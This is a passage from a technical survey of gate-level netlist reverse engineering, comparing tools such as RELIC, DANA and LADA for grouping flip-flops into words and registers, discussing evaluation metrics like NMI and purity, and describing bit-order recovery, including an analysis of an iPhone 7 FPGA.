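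The bits at the ends of an adder are also hard to group with the rest. *RELIC-FUN* (Geist, Meade and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a processor in which a carry flag feeds the lowest bit of the adder and the highest bit feeds the same flag. The optimizer may merge the gates at either end with the logic around the flag, so that the end bits no longer look like the bits in the middle. A method that compares shapes may then mistake the carry into the lowest bit for a control signal.

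### Simplifying cones with control signals

*On Using Control Signals for Word-Level Identification in a Gate-Level Netlist* (Tashjian and Davoodi, 2015) addresses cones that match only partly. It uses control signals, which are plentiful in modern chips because design tools insert many of them automatically.

Suppose three bits of a word compute x_i AND y_i, but the fourth computes

(x_3 AND y_3) OR (t AND z).

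If t is a control signal, an algorithm can set it to 0, which makes the second term always 0 and the fourth cone the same as the other three. Finding t is the hard part, because a netlist does not mark which wires are control signals. Tashjian and Davoodi look for a small set of relevant control signals among cones that already partly match. This cannot help with the added constant, because no signal in that circuit could turn s_3 into a copy of s_2.

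Their method compares cones by hashing each one into a short code that depends on the shape of its tree of gates. Comparing two codes is much faster than matching two graphs gate by gate. They tested the method on benchmark circuits whose words they already knew, and report that it identified many of the words with high accuracy.

Meade, Shamsi and colleagues (2018), in *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering*, criticize how Tashjian and Davoodi measured the method's success, which was to count the words it found whole or in fragments. If the method merges two words into one group, that group contains all the bits of both, so this kind of count could credit the method with finding both words even though it has lost the boundary between them. Meade and colleagues could not tell whether the evaluation penalized such mergers.

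### A similarity score

RELIC, a tool Meade, Jin and colleagues presented in 2016, gives each pair of wires a score between 0 and 1. It first rewrites the netlist with only AND gates, OR gates and inverters, so an XOR becomes an OR of two ANDs. If an AND feeds another AND, RELIC merges them, and it does the same for ORs, so a chain of small gates looks the same as one wide gate. It labels each remaining element to distinguish inputs, ANDs, ORs and flip-flops.

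To score two wires to a depth d, RELIC follows these steps:

1. If the two elements have different labels, the score is 0.
2. If d is 0, the score is the smaller number of inputs divided by the larger.
3. Otherwise, RELIC scores every input of one element against every input of the other to depth d − 1, and keeps the pairs that reach a threshold.
4. From these it forms as many pairs as possible without using any input twice. The score is the number of pairs divided by the larger number of inputs.

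The bits s_2 and s_3 from the example show how this works. Inverters have no label, so XOR and NOT XOR have the same shape, an OR of two ANDs. Each AND combines a bit of a with a carry. At depth 1, RELIC only counts the inputs of the ANDs. The counts agree, so the score is 1. At depth 2 it also compares the carries, and finds an AND in s_2 but an OR in s_3. The bits of a match and the carries do not, so each pair of ANDs scores 1/2. With a threshold of 0.8, RELIC discards these pairs and the final score is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps them and the final score is 1. (This calculation skips the merging of gates, which does not change the result at these settings.)

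Two bits of the same word can go from complete similarity to none when the search goes one level deeper. This happens because RELIC applies the threshold at every level, and a partial match just below it counts as zero.

RELIC can also compare one cone with the inverse of another by swapping the AND and OR labels, which helps when a register stores some bits inverted. *ReIGNN* (2021) describes the same comparison in fastRELIC, a faster successor. This comparison does not help with s_2 and s_3, because the swap changes the OR at the top of the cone as well as the carry.

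### Dissimilar flip-flops as control logic

Meade, Jin and colleagues built RELIC mainly to find the flip-flops of the control logic, rather than words. These flip-flops usually lack the similar neighbors that a data bit has in its word, so RELIC counts, for each flip-flop, how many others are similar to it. Flip-flops with no similar partner usually become the candidates for control logic.

They tested four designs, normally to a depth of 7:

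| Design | Gates | Flip-flops | Threshold for similar pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RS232 serial interface | 168 | 59 | 0.8 | 79.6% |
| RSA encryption core | 2,139 | 555 | 0.8 | 95.3% |
| 8051 microcontroller | 6,590 | 578 | 0.9 | 89.1% |
| AES encryption core | 12,576 | 3,968 | 0.8 | 100% |

RELIC found all the control flip-flops, and its only errors were mistaking data flip-flops for control. In the serial interface, it flagged about a third of the flip-flops as control, although only about a tenth were. Meade and colleagues attribute this to the design, which joins two independent modules, so flip-flops from different modules can look alike and obscure the real similarities.

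Accuracy can be high here even if the method is not very useful, because most flip-flops in a large design are data flip-flops. In *RELIC-GNN*, Pan, Dong and colleagues (2025) reimplemented fastRELIC and ran it on 18 netlists. It found 97% of the control flip-flops on average and had an accuracy of 81%, but only 19% of the flip-flops it flagged were control. In one netlist with 4,171 flip-flops, its accuracy was 98%, but only three of the roughly 80 it flagged were control flip-flops.

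The method raises these false alarms when it finds too few flip-flops similar to a data flip-flop. Some of the flagged flip-flops may hold one-bit values, but others probably hold bits that synthesis has made different from the rest of their word. An algorithm that grouped flip-flops by the same scores would leave those bits out of the word.

### Comparing functions instead of shapes

Geist and colleagues designed RELIC-FUN to be less sensitive to how optimization rearranges gates. For each flip-flop, it searches backwards from the data input until it has a cut with a chosen number of inputs, usually four. It then writes out the cut's truth table, the list of outputs for all possible inputs, and compares it with those of other flip-flops under every order of the inputs. The tool ignores any flip-flop for which it finds no cut with six or fewer inputs, because a six-input truth table has 64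 rows and fits into one 64-bit integer.

Flip-flops with the same function form a class. Like RELIC, the tool then looks for flip-flops that match no others. A flip-flop alone in its class probably belongs to the control logic, while those in large classes probably store data.

Geist and colleagues compared the two tools on seven netlists, first as the synthesis tool produced them and then after further optimization with another program. They looked at the signals each tool ranked as most likely to be control, and judged by hand which ones were of high quality, such as those belonging to a state machine. Four of the designs had more than a couple of control signals to find:

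| Design | RELIC, original | RELIC-FUN, original | RELIC, optimized | RELIC-FUN, optimized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UART serial interface | 28% of 29 | 33% of 24 | 50% of 8 | 50% of 6 |
| RSA core | 67% of 3 | 27% of 11 | 0% of 4 | 100% of 3 |
| Ethernet controller | 25% of 8 | 56% of 48 | 60% of 5 | 65% of 23 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 63% of 43 | 47% of 43 | 57% of 7 | 100% of 6 |

RELIC did better on two of the original netlists, but RELIC-FUN matched or beat it on every optimized one. This supports the idea that optimization preserves functions better than shapes. However, the numbers are small, with the perfect result on the optimized RSA core resting on three signals, and the percentages do not show how many control signals either tool missed.

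Comparing functions does not solve the problem of the added constant either. The four sum bits of `a + 5` have different functions, so if RELIC-FUN compared their whole cones, it would put each bit in its own class and report all four as control logic. Ignoring inversions would not help, because the functions have different numbers of inputs.

RELIC-FUN still depends partly on how the gates are arranged. A wire can have several cuts with four inputs, and the tool keeps only the first one it finds. Two flip-flops with the same overall function can therefore end up in different classes if the optimizer has arranged their gates differently. The tool of Subramanyan and colleagues avoids this by keeping every cut. Geist and colleagues leave that change to future work.

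### Signals as points in space

In 2018, Meade, Shamsi and colleagues turned from control logic to words. One of their methods, REWIND, uses the RELIC score directly. It picks a random ungrouped wire, groups it with all other ungrouped wires that are similar enough to it, and repeats this until no ungrouped wires are left. Another method, REBUS, starts from input words that the analyst supplies and follows them forward through the circuit, merging wires if their scores are high enough.

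Their third method, REPCA, describes each wire by a list of numbers instead of comparing cones gate by gate. The list includes:

- how many signals are in its fan-in and fan-out at various depths
- what type of gate drives it, and whether that element is a flip-flop
- how many clock cycles separate it from the chip's inputs and outputs
- how many gates separate it from the nearest flip-flop in each direction.

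Many of these numbers rise and fall together. Principal component analysis replaces them with weighted sums, chosen so that the first few capture as much of the variation between wires as possible. REPCA keeps three of these sums, treats each wire as a point in three-dimensional space, and groups wires that lie close together. (Researchers can group neurons in a similar way, by treating each neuron's weights as a point.) A small difference in a wire's cone moves its point only slightly, whereas it would make an exact match fail. But wires from unrelated words can also have nearly the same numbers and be grouped together by mistake.

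REPCA groups bits whose similarity passes a cutoff, which it derives from the number of words the user expects in the circuit. An analyst with an unknown chip can only guess this number.

Meade and colleagues compared the results with the words in the RTL, using normalized mutual information, a measure of agreement between two groupings that is 1 for a perfect match. The baseline grouped flip-flops that shared control signals. Each value in the table is an average over the settings they tried, and for REWIND and REBUS it comes from the best search depth:

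| Design | True words | Shared control signals | REPCA | REWIND | REBUS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AES core | 405 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| MSP430 microcontroller | 133 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 121 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| RSA core | 16 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

REPCA has the lowest average of the three new methods on every design. The averages somewhat understate its performance, because the researchers found that it worked best when the expected word count was close to the true one, but they only tried counts between 4 and 200, and the AES core has 405 words. REBUS did best on the three larger designs, but it started with correct words that the other methods did not have. On the small RSA core, the simple baseline beat the other methods. Meade and colleagues suggest that the design may be too small to have much repeated structure.

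REWIND and REPCA produce partitions, since a wire that has joined one word can't join another. If a wire is similar to two starting wires, it goes to whichever the algorithm picks first. Meade and colleagues acknowledge that real words can overlap, for instance when the optimizer keeps only one copy of a signal that appears in two words. The correct answer is then a cover with overlapping words, which neither method can produce.

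### Learning what counts as similar

All these scores require someone to decide in advance which differences matter. *ReBERT* (Zhang, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2025) instead trains a language model to make the comparison. BERT converts a sequence of tokens, normally pieces of words, into vectors that take the whole sequence into account, so ReBERT first has to turn the circuit's gates into a sequence.

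*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026), which uses another BERT model to look for Trojans, illustrates one way to do this. The method rewrites complex gates as simple ones, so that the model does not depend on the gates of a particular factory. It then converts the surroundings of each gate into tokens without the original names. In this style, the cone of s_3 might become

XOR, input, OR, input, AND, input, input.

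A sequence like this can obscure the wiring. If one input of a gate has a large cone, the token for the other input may come dozens of places later, even though both connect directly to the same gate. ReBERT therefore also encodes each gate's place in the tree. This is one of three encodings that the method combines, according to *Best Paper Candidate* (2024), an announcement by the research group WISCAD.

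A learned comparison could handle the added constant. If the training circuits contain many such additions, a model can learn that an XOR above an AND often belongs with a NOT XOR above an OR. Any general rule about shapes that grouped these would also group many unrelated wires. But the model's judgment is statistical, so a high score does not prove that two bits belong together. Zhao and Shamsi, in *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting*, point out that such learned methods can become less accurate when someone rearranges a circuit without changing its function. Formal comparison of functions is not affected by such rearrangement.

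RELIC-GNN, the method of Pan and colleagues, also learns its comparison, but without examples of correct groups. It trains a network to compress each flip-flop's cone into a single number from which another network can reconstruct the description of the gates. Flip-flops with almost equal numbers form a group, and groups with fewer than four members count as control logic because datapaths are normally at least four bits wide. The method found all the control flip-flops in 19 netlists and raised the average precision to 30%, compared with 19% for fastRELIC, so about seven in ten flagged flip-flops were still false alarms. The largest netlist had 113,432 flip-flops, of which ten were control, and the method flagged about 1,700.

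In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), each language-model agent rewrites a single cone as RTL, and a formal check confirms that the code is equivalent to the gates. This succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. A copy of the gates would also pass the check, so the researchers require the code to be more compact than the netlist. Unlike a similarity score, the proof catches errors in function, but it does not catch wrong word boundaries.

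### How far back to look

Most of these methods require the user to set the search depth. *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026), a paper on grouping flip-flops, describes this as the main limitation of RELIC and similar methods. A shallow search may miss the structure that distinguishes two words, while a deep one takes longer and may include gates unrelated to the word. The best depth can also vary between netlists.

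The 2018 experiments by Meade and colleagues show how much this matters. These are REWIND's average scores, again as normalized mutual information:

| Design | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AES core | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | – |
| MSP430 microcontroller | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
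| RSA core | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Results for the two microcontrollers improve with every additional level, but results for the RSA core get worse after depth 3. On the AES core, the average run took about two and a half minutes at depth 2 and 76 minutes at depth 5. There is no result for depth 6, and the researchers stopped any run that took more than two hours.

Depth and threshold also affect each other. In their 2016 tests, Meade, Jin and colleagues had to use a smaller depth for the 8051 because its cones were so large. Many pairs of flip-flops then looked more similar than they should have, so the researchers raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. Learned comparisons do not necessarily remove the problem. RELIC-GNN traces back six levels in every circuit, which its designers expect to be enough in most cases because control logic usually has short paths. RELIC-FUN limits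 the number of inputs instead of the depth, but someone still has to choose the limit.

With a known design, researchers can try several depths and keep the one whose results best match the RTL. An analyst with an unknown chip has no RTL to compare against and cannot tell from the scores which depth is right. Karadağ and colleagues count such hand-tuned parameters among the obstacles to automating netlist analysis. An analyst can avoid choosing a depth by ignoring the gates between flip-flops and comparing only which flip-flops feed which others.

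## Grouping flip-flops into registers by data flow

The bits of a register usually get data from the same places and send it to the same places, even when the gates in between differ from bit to bit. Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) used this regularity to build a tool, DANA, described in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*. DANA uses only which flip-flops feed which others, not what the gates compute, so the user doesn't have to choose a search depth. When the researchers also compared the shapes of the logic between flip-flops, the results got worse.

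### The flip-flop graph

DANA follows each flip-flop's output forward through the gates until it reaches other flip-flops. These are the first flip-flop's successors, and it is one of their predecessors. DANA then drops the gates, leaving a graph of flip-flops.

Take a circuit with two 3-bit registers, a and b, which both load a new value in every clock cycle. Register a loads the sum b + x, where x comes from the chip's input pins. Bit i of register b loads

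a_i XOR (NOT a_{i+1} AND a_{i+2}),

where the indices wrap around, so that 0 follows 2. Bit i of a sum depends on bits 0 to i of the numbers added, while every bit of b depends on all three bits of a. This gives the following graph:

| Flip-flop | Predecessors | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| a_0 | b_0 | b_0, b_1, b_2 |
| a_1 | b_0, b_1 | b_0, b_1, b_2 |
| a_2 | b_0, b_1, b_2 | b_0, b_1, b_2 |
| b_0 | a_0, a_1, a_2 | a_0, a_1, a_2 |
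| b_1 | a_0, a_1, a_2 | a_1, a_2 |
| b_2 | a_0, a_1, a_2 | a_2 |

DANA has to find the two registers without their names. All flip-flops in a group must have the same clock and the same control signals, such as enable or reset, as all six do in this circuit. They must also belong to the same stage, an estimate of where they sit in the flow of data. DANA assumes that all successors of a flip-flop belong to one stage, and that all its predecessors do too. The successors of a_0 are the three bits of b, so these form one stage, and the successors of b_0 form another. Here the stages match the registers, but in a real design one stage can contain many registers. DANA uses stages only to reject proposed groups.

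### Passes and votes

DANA has nine procedures, called passes, that each turn one grouping into another:

- Two merge groups that have the same predecessor groups or the same successor groups.
- Two do the same but repeat until nothing changes.
- Two split a group if its flip-flops have different predecessor or successor groups.
- Two merge groups whose flip-flops have the same number of predecessors or successors.
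- One merges groups with the same clock and control signals.

If a merger would break a rule, the pass leaves the groups as they were.

Each flip-flop starts as its own group. The predecessor pass merges the three bits of b, which all have the same predecessors. It cannot yet merge the bits of a, because the carries in the adder give each bit different predecessors. But once b is a single group, all three bits of a have the same predecessor group, and a second pass can merge them. DANA can therefore group the bits of an adder's output even though each bit has a different function.

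DANA tries every combination of two passes. With only the predecessor, successor and control-signal passes, there are nine sequences, which find these registers:

| First pass | Then predecessors | Then successors | Then control signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessors | a and b | a and b | b |
| Successors | a and b | a and b | a |
| Control signals | b | a | neither |

The control-signal pass achieves nothing here. It tries to merge all six flip-flops, and the stage rule forbids this.

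DANA then counts how many of the resulting groupings contain each group. Registers a and b each appear in six groupings, and each group of one flip-flop appears in three. From the groups within 10% of the highest count, DANA picks the one that would leave the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight, because data mostly flows through larger registers. It discards the candidates that conflict with this choice and repeats the selection. In the example every group is smaller than eight, so the size preference makes no difference and DANA selects both a and b.

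The next round starts from this result. Now a's only predecessor is b and b's only predecessor is a, so the groups no longer match. The stage rule still prevents the control-signal pass from merging them. Nothing changes in this round, so DANA stops and outputs the current partition.

Albartus and colleagues stress that DANA has no "magic" values for the user to choose. The numbers eight and 10% are somewhat arbitrary, but they are the same for every design. The user can supply expected register widths, for example from a datasheet, and DANA then prioritizes groups of those widths.

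### Purity and normalized mutual information

In the example, a_2 and all three bits of b have three predecessors. Without the stage rule, the pass that compares numbers of predecessors would therefore produce this wrong grouping:

{a_0}, {a_1}, {a_2, b_0, b_1, b_2}.

Albartus and colleagues use two scores to measure such errors, both defined in Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*. To calculate purity, they count the flip-flops in each group that come from its most common true register, add up these counts, and divide by the total number of flip-flops. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 3)/6 = 0.83. Purity falls when a group mixes registers but not when a tool splits a register, so a tool that put every flip-flop in its own group would have a purity of 1.

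Normalized mutual information (NMI) also takes account of broken registers. If G is the proposed grouping and T the true one, then

NMI = 2 I(G; T) / (H(G) + H(T)).

The entropy H is the average amount of information, in bits, needed to say which group a randomly chosen flip-flop belongs to. For groups that contain fractions p_1, p_2, … of the flip-flops, it is

H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + …).

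The mutual information I(G; T) is how much of the information about the true register one already has after learning the proposed group.

The two true registers are equally large, so H(T) = 1. The proposed groups contain 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6 of the flip-flops, so H(G) = 1.25. For a_0 and a_1, the proposed group settles which register the flip-flop belongs to. For the other four, the register is b with probability 3/4, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Therefore

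I(G; T) = 1 − (4/6) × 0.81 = 0.46,

NMI = 2 × 0.46 / (1.25 + 1) = 0.41.

Putting all six flip-flops in one group would give an NMI of 0. Leaving each one in its own group would give 0.56, which is higher than the score for the wrong grouping, even though it contains no information about the registers. This score can be even higher in larger designs. With 2,048 flip-flops in 64 32-bit registers, H(T) is 6 and H(G) is 11, so the NMI is 12/17, or 0.71.

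According to Stanford NLP's textbook, dividing mutual information by the entropies corrects its bias toward many small groups. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) argue in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that normalized mutual information (NMI) still has this bias. When they tested algorithms that find communities in networks, the bias significantly changed which ones seemed best. An NMI of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that a tool found 70% of the registers, and it helps to check purity as well.

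### Errors that may not matter

Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine open-source designs, each synthesized for both an FPGA and a custom chip. The largest was OpenTitan, a security chip with more than 20,000 flip-flops. To get the reference grouping, they kept the RTL register names in the netlists and grouped flip-flops by name. DANA did not use these names. It scored above 0.90 on both measures for most designs.

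DANA made opposite errors on two designs with lower scores. The DES encryption core has separate hardware for each of the cipher's 16 rounds. In each round, DANA merged a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit group. The key is the largest part of this group, so the group's purity is 56/120, or 0.47, close to the 0.48 for the whole design. When the researchers supplied expected widths, DANA separated the three registers, and purity and NMI both rose to 0.98. In the custom-chip version of a SHA-3 core, DANA split one large register into a chain of pieces, most about 32 bits wide. Purity was 0.99, but NMI was 0.67.

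Albartus and colleagues argue that these outputs are not wrong, because an analyst could still recognize the 16 rounds of DES and see that the SHA-3 pieces belong together. This is reasonable if the analyst wants an overview of the chip. Someone looking for the DES key would still have to separate it from the data.

On an unknown chip, analysts can only check whether the groups fit what they know about the design. For OpenTitan, the researchers knew from public descriptions that the chip supports AES-256 encryption and two related hash functions, so they looked for 128-, 256- and 512-bit registers and used the connections to work out their roles. For example, the AES key register feeds the register that holds the data during encryption, but receives nothing back. They expected one 512-bit message register for one of the hash functions, but DANA reported sixteen 32-bit registers. DANA's grouping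 matched the official specification, so a group that looks wrong to an analyst may be correct.

### Adding the positions of cells

Analysts who photograph a chip also learn where each gate and flip-flop sits. Layout tools tend to place connected elements close together to keep the wires short, so the bits of a register are often neighbors. Albartus and colleagues suggested using these positions in future work. Xu and Pagliarini (2026) did so in *Layout and Dataflow Analysis* with LADA, an extension of DANA.

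LADA first adds a distance check to DANA's passes. It draws a rectangle around each group and blocks a merger if the rectangles are more than a quarter of the chip's width apart. It also blocks a split if the resulting pieces would be close together. After DANA finishes, LADA joins fragments of registers and splits groups that seem to contain several registers.

Positions are not enough on their own. In a RISC-V processor that Xu and Pagliarini plotted, some registers overlapped and others were spread over a wide area. They expect that a method using only coordinates would probably put most of the flip-flops into one huge group. LADA therefore combines six kinds of evidence when it decides whether to join two groups:

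| Evidence | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Similar predecessors | 0.25 |
| Similar successors | 0.15 |
| Physical closeness | 0.20 |
| Same clock wire | 0.10 |
| Same clock source, ignoring buffers and inverters | 0.20 |
| Similar numbers of predecessors and successors | 0.10 |

Each kind of evidence gets a value between 0 and 1, and LADA joins the groups if the weighted sum is above 0.75. For predecessors, the value is the number the two groups share divided by the number that either has. Groups with predecessors {p, q, r} and {q, r, s} get 2/4, whereas DANA's predecessor pass would simply treat them as different. For physical closeness, LADA finds each flip-flop's 16 nearest neighbors, calculates the fraction of each group that has such a neighbor relationship with the other group, and uses the lower fraction.

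The weights show how much LADA still relies on the netlist. Two groups can score up to 0.80 with no physical closeness, but only up to 0.70 without clock evidence, which is too low for LADA to merge them.

Xu and Pagliarini synthesized DANA's nine designs again with a different library of cells and ran both tools:

| Design | Flip-flops | NMI, DANA | NMI, LADA | Purity, DANA | Purity, LADA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
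| AES core | 6,720 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.257 | 0.652 |
| RSA core | 8,715 | 0.758 | 0.930 | 0.827 | 0.882 |
| DES core | 1,984 | 0.849 | 0.929 | 0.488 | 0.964 |
| edge processor | 2,929 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.940 | 0.942 |
| ibex processor | 2,303 | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| open8 processor | 208 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.899 |
| OpenTitan | 22,203 | 0.928 | 0.934 | 0.867 | 0.830 |
| PRESENT core | 151 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
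| SHA-3 core | 2,245 | 0.665 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The average NMI rose from 0.858 to 0.951. Nearly all of the gain came from the five encryption and hashing cores, while the three processors and OpenTitan barely changed. LADA also repaired the broken SHA-3 register almost completely.

However, Xu and Pagliarini used these nine designs to set LADA's thresholds. They then ran it with the same settings on 60 other open-source designs, which is a fairer test. The average NMI on those designs rose only from 0.871 to 0.896. It went up for 37 designs and down for 18, mostly by very little. Average purity was 0.778 for both tools, so LADA's groups mixed different registers about as much as DANA's. DANA already scored above 0.90 on 31 of these designs, which left less room for improvement.

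### What clock gating contributes

A register often has to keep its value until an enable signal makes it load a new one. Clock gating is one way to do this, and it saves power by stopping the clock from reaching the register while the enable is off. According to YosysHQ's *clockgate*, the Yosys tool gives each set of flip-flops with the same clock and enable its own clock-gating cell. The flip-flops in the set then share a clock wire that no other flip-flop uses. Such a set is often exactly one register, so the clock wire practically identifies it.

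Xu and Pagliarini suspected that DANA depended on these wires, so they synthesized every design a second time without clock gating:

| Designs | Tool | NMI with gating | NMI without | Purity with gating | Purity without |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine DANA designs | DANA | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.805 | 0.524 |
| Nine DANA designs | LADA | 0.951 | 0.648 | 0.900 | 0.605 |
| 60 further designs | DANA | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.778 | 0.373 |
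| 60 further designs | LADA | 0.896 | 0.574 | 0.778 | 0.370 |

Removing clock gating lowered both tools' NMI by at least 0.30, much more than using the cells' positions raised it. The resulting scores are lower than the 0.71 for leaving the flip-flops ungrouped in the example with 2,048 flip-flops, although that figure varies between designs.

This can happen in the small circuit. Suppose a and b now have separate enable signals, which come from the chip's pins. With clock gating, they also have separate clock wires, so the control-signal pass finds both registers immediately. If there is no clock gating and the flip-flops have no enable pins, the synthesis tool has to put a multiplexer in front of each flip-flop to feed the old value back while the enable is off. The enable signals are then part of the logic that DANA drops, and all six flip-flops have the same clock.

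Each flip-flop is now also its own predecessor. The predecessors of b_0 are a_0, a_1, a_2 and b_0, while those of b_1 are a_0, a_1, a_2 and b_1. No two flip-flops have the same set any more, so the predecessor and successor passes cannot merge anything. The stage rule also fails, because the successors of a_0 now include a_0 as well as the bits of b. By the published rules, all six flip-flops are then in one stage, and nothing prevents the control-signal pass from merging them. In the vote among the same nine sequences, this 6-bit group gets five votes and each single flip-flop gets four. DANA would report one 6-bit register, with a purity of 0.5 and an NMI of 0.

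In many designs, the strongest evidence for a register is its enable condition, which the designer wrote into the RTL and which clock gating preserves as a separate wire. In some designs, data flow alone can be enough. All flip-flops in the AES and DES cores that Albartus and colleagues tested had the same clock and control signals, but DANA still recovered the rounds. Data in these cores moves from one round to the next, so the registers don't need to hold old values.

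Adding positions did not make the results reliable for designs without clock gating. LADA's NMI was 0.73 higher than DANA's on one of the 60 designs and more than 0.80 lower on another. Xu and Pagliarini point out that clock gating is common practice, so the results with gating still apply to many real chips.

### Register names as ground truth

Flip-flops that share an enable signal load at the same time, but the designer may not have thought of them as one word. Rao and Sisco (2024), in *Register Aggregation for Hardware Decompilation*, group flip-flops by their enable signal alone. In one multiplier, all the registers in the source code had the same enable, so the method combined them into one 131-bit register. In a divider, it combined two 32-bit registers and a 1-bit register into one 65-bit register. Neither change affects what the circuit does. Rao and Sisco consider this merging an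 improvement on the source code, but it would count as an error in a comparison with register names.

In *Leveraging FPGA Primitives to Improve Word Reconstruction during Netlist Reverse Engineering*, McKendrick, Simpson and colleagues argue that no algorithm can always match the designer's words. For example, the designer of a processor may store an instruction in one register, or use separate registers for the operation code and each of its arguments. Both versions of the RTL produce the same netlist. An algorithm given only the netlist must return the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one.

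The effect of such choices on the scores depends on how common they are. Suppose an algorithm correctly finds 64 registers of 32 bits. If the designer had declared one of them as four 8-bit registers, the NMI would fall only from 1 to 0.997. If the designer had split all 64 this way, the NMI would fall to 0.86 and purity to 0.25, although the algorithm's output would be just as sensible. An average NMI of 0.86 therefore doesn't by itself show how many real mistakes a tool makes.

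Names are more useful for comparing results on the same designs. The fall without clock gating can't be due to arbitrary naming, because the RTL was the same in both cases. LADA's gain of 0.025 on the 60 designs is harder to interpret, since a gain that small could partly come from matching designers' habits more closely.

An experiment by McKendrick and colleagues suggests that designers' names partly reflect how a circuit uses its bits. FPGAs contain ready-made adders, memories and multipliers, whose ports usually carry whole words. The researchers grouped flip-flops that connect directly to the same port, then started a method similar to DANA from these groups. On a set of larger and more varied FPGA designs, this raised average NMI from 0.80 to 0.92 and purity from 0.59 to 0.82, while DANA itself scored 0.80 and 0.64. The port connections would not have brought the groups so much closer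 to the designers' words if those words had little to do with how the circuit uses its bits.

When a group doesn't match the names, the netlist may show whether the tool missed something. If the tool merged two registers that have different enables or send their data to different places, it overlooked evidence. If nothing in the netlist distinguishes the registers, the tool could have separated them only by luck. NMI and purity treat both cases alike. Karadağ and colleagues describe the lack of agreed definitions of ground truth as a fundamental problem for the field. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem when two sparse autoencoders find different features in the same model.

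It is also possible to judge groups by how useful they are. The system in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, whose agents rewrite cones as RTL, forms each cone from a group of flip-flops. It finds the groups by repeatedly separating flip-flops with different enables, connections or dependencies on other groups. The researchers require the proven code to be so compact that

1 − (Boolean operators in the code) / (Boolean operators in the netlist)

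is more than 60%. They tried five ways of dividing up the netlist, and only the one based on these groups led to successful recoveries. This shows that the groups help to describe the circuit briefly, without assuming that the designer's choice of registers was the only correct one.

Whichever standard an analyst uses, the registers from DANA and LADA are unordered sets of flip-flops, so the analyst still has to find the order of the bits.

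## Recovering the order of bits and the arithmetic they perform

If a 4-bit register contains three ones and a zero, its value could be 7, 11, 13 or 14, depending on which flip-flop stores which bit. A set of bits represents a number only when each bit has a place value. The value of an unsigned word with bits b_0 to b_{n−1} is the sum of 2^i · b_i for i from 0 to n−1.

In two's complement, the usual format for signed numbers, the highest of n bits counts as −2^{n−1}, so the four possible values become 7, −5, −3 and −2. A 32-bit register has about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders, so an analyst needs evidence from the circuit to choose among them. Neural networks can represent numbers without place values, for instance as angles.

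### Cues from addition

A bitwise AND gives no such evidence, but an addition does because of its carries. In the circuit for `s = a + 5`, whose four sum bits all have different functions, the order shows up in simple counts:

| Position | Sum bits that the input bit affects | Input bits that the sum bit depends on |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

The lowest input bit of an adder can affect every sum bit through the carries, while the highest affects only one. Counting the sum bits that each input bit affects can therefore reveal the order of the input bits, but not always. In `s = a + 4`, where a has four bits, a_0 and a_1 pass through unchanged. Each of a_0, a_1 and a_3 affects one sum bit and a_2 affects two, so the counts don't match the order. Nothing in this circuit distinguishes a_0 from a_1, so the analyst would have to look at the surrounding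 logic to order them.

The counts also don't show which operand a bit belongs to. When a circuit adds two variable words, a_i and b_i have the same place value, so exchanging them doesn't change the sum. For two 32-bit operands, 2^31 ways of dividing the input bits into two words fit the adder equally well.

FPGAs make both problems easier because they contain ready-made carry gates, which synthesis tools chain together to build adders and counters. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* uses these chains to find words. A bit's place in the chain also gives its place in the word, and the carry-gate pin it enters often shows which operand it belongs to.

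### The FPGA in the iPhone 7

In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) used these cues on a commercial chip without its source code. The chip is an FPGA in the iPhone 7, named Maggie in Apple's firmware. Its netlist had 5,046 gates, including 422 carry gates and 1,342 flip-flops. The researchers built candidate adders and counters around the carry chains and used a solver to check each against a formula. They found registers with an extended version of DANA and grouped multiplexers by their select signals.

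This gave them the bit order of the adders and counters. The ports of the FPGA's built-in memories and multipliers also have a known order. The researchers then passed these orders along the wires to registers and multiplexers. For example, if output 0 of an adder goes to a flip-flop, that flip-flop becomes a candidate for bit 0 of its register.

A later version of the tool resolves conflicts between the candidate orders for a group of pins. If three pins receive the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, these differ only in their starting point, so the tool numbers the pins 0, 1, 2. If they receive 0, 1, 2 twice and 4, 3, 7 once, the tool gives each pin the number it received most often. The tool also ignores control logic, which has no natural bit order and made the results worse.

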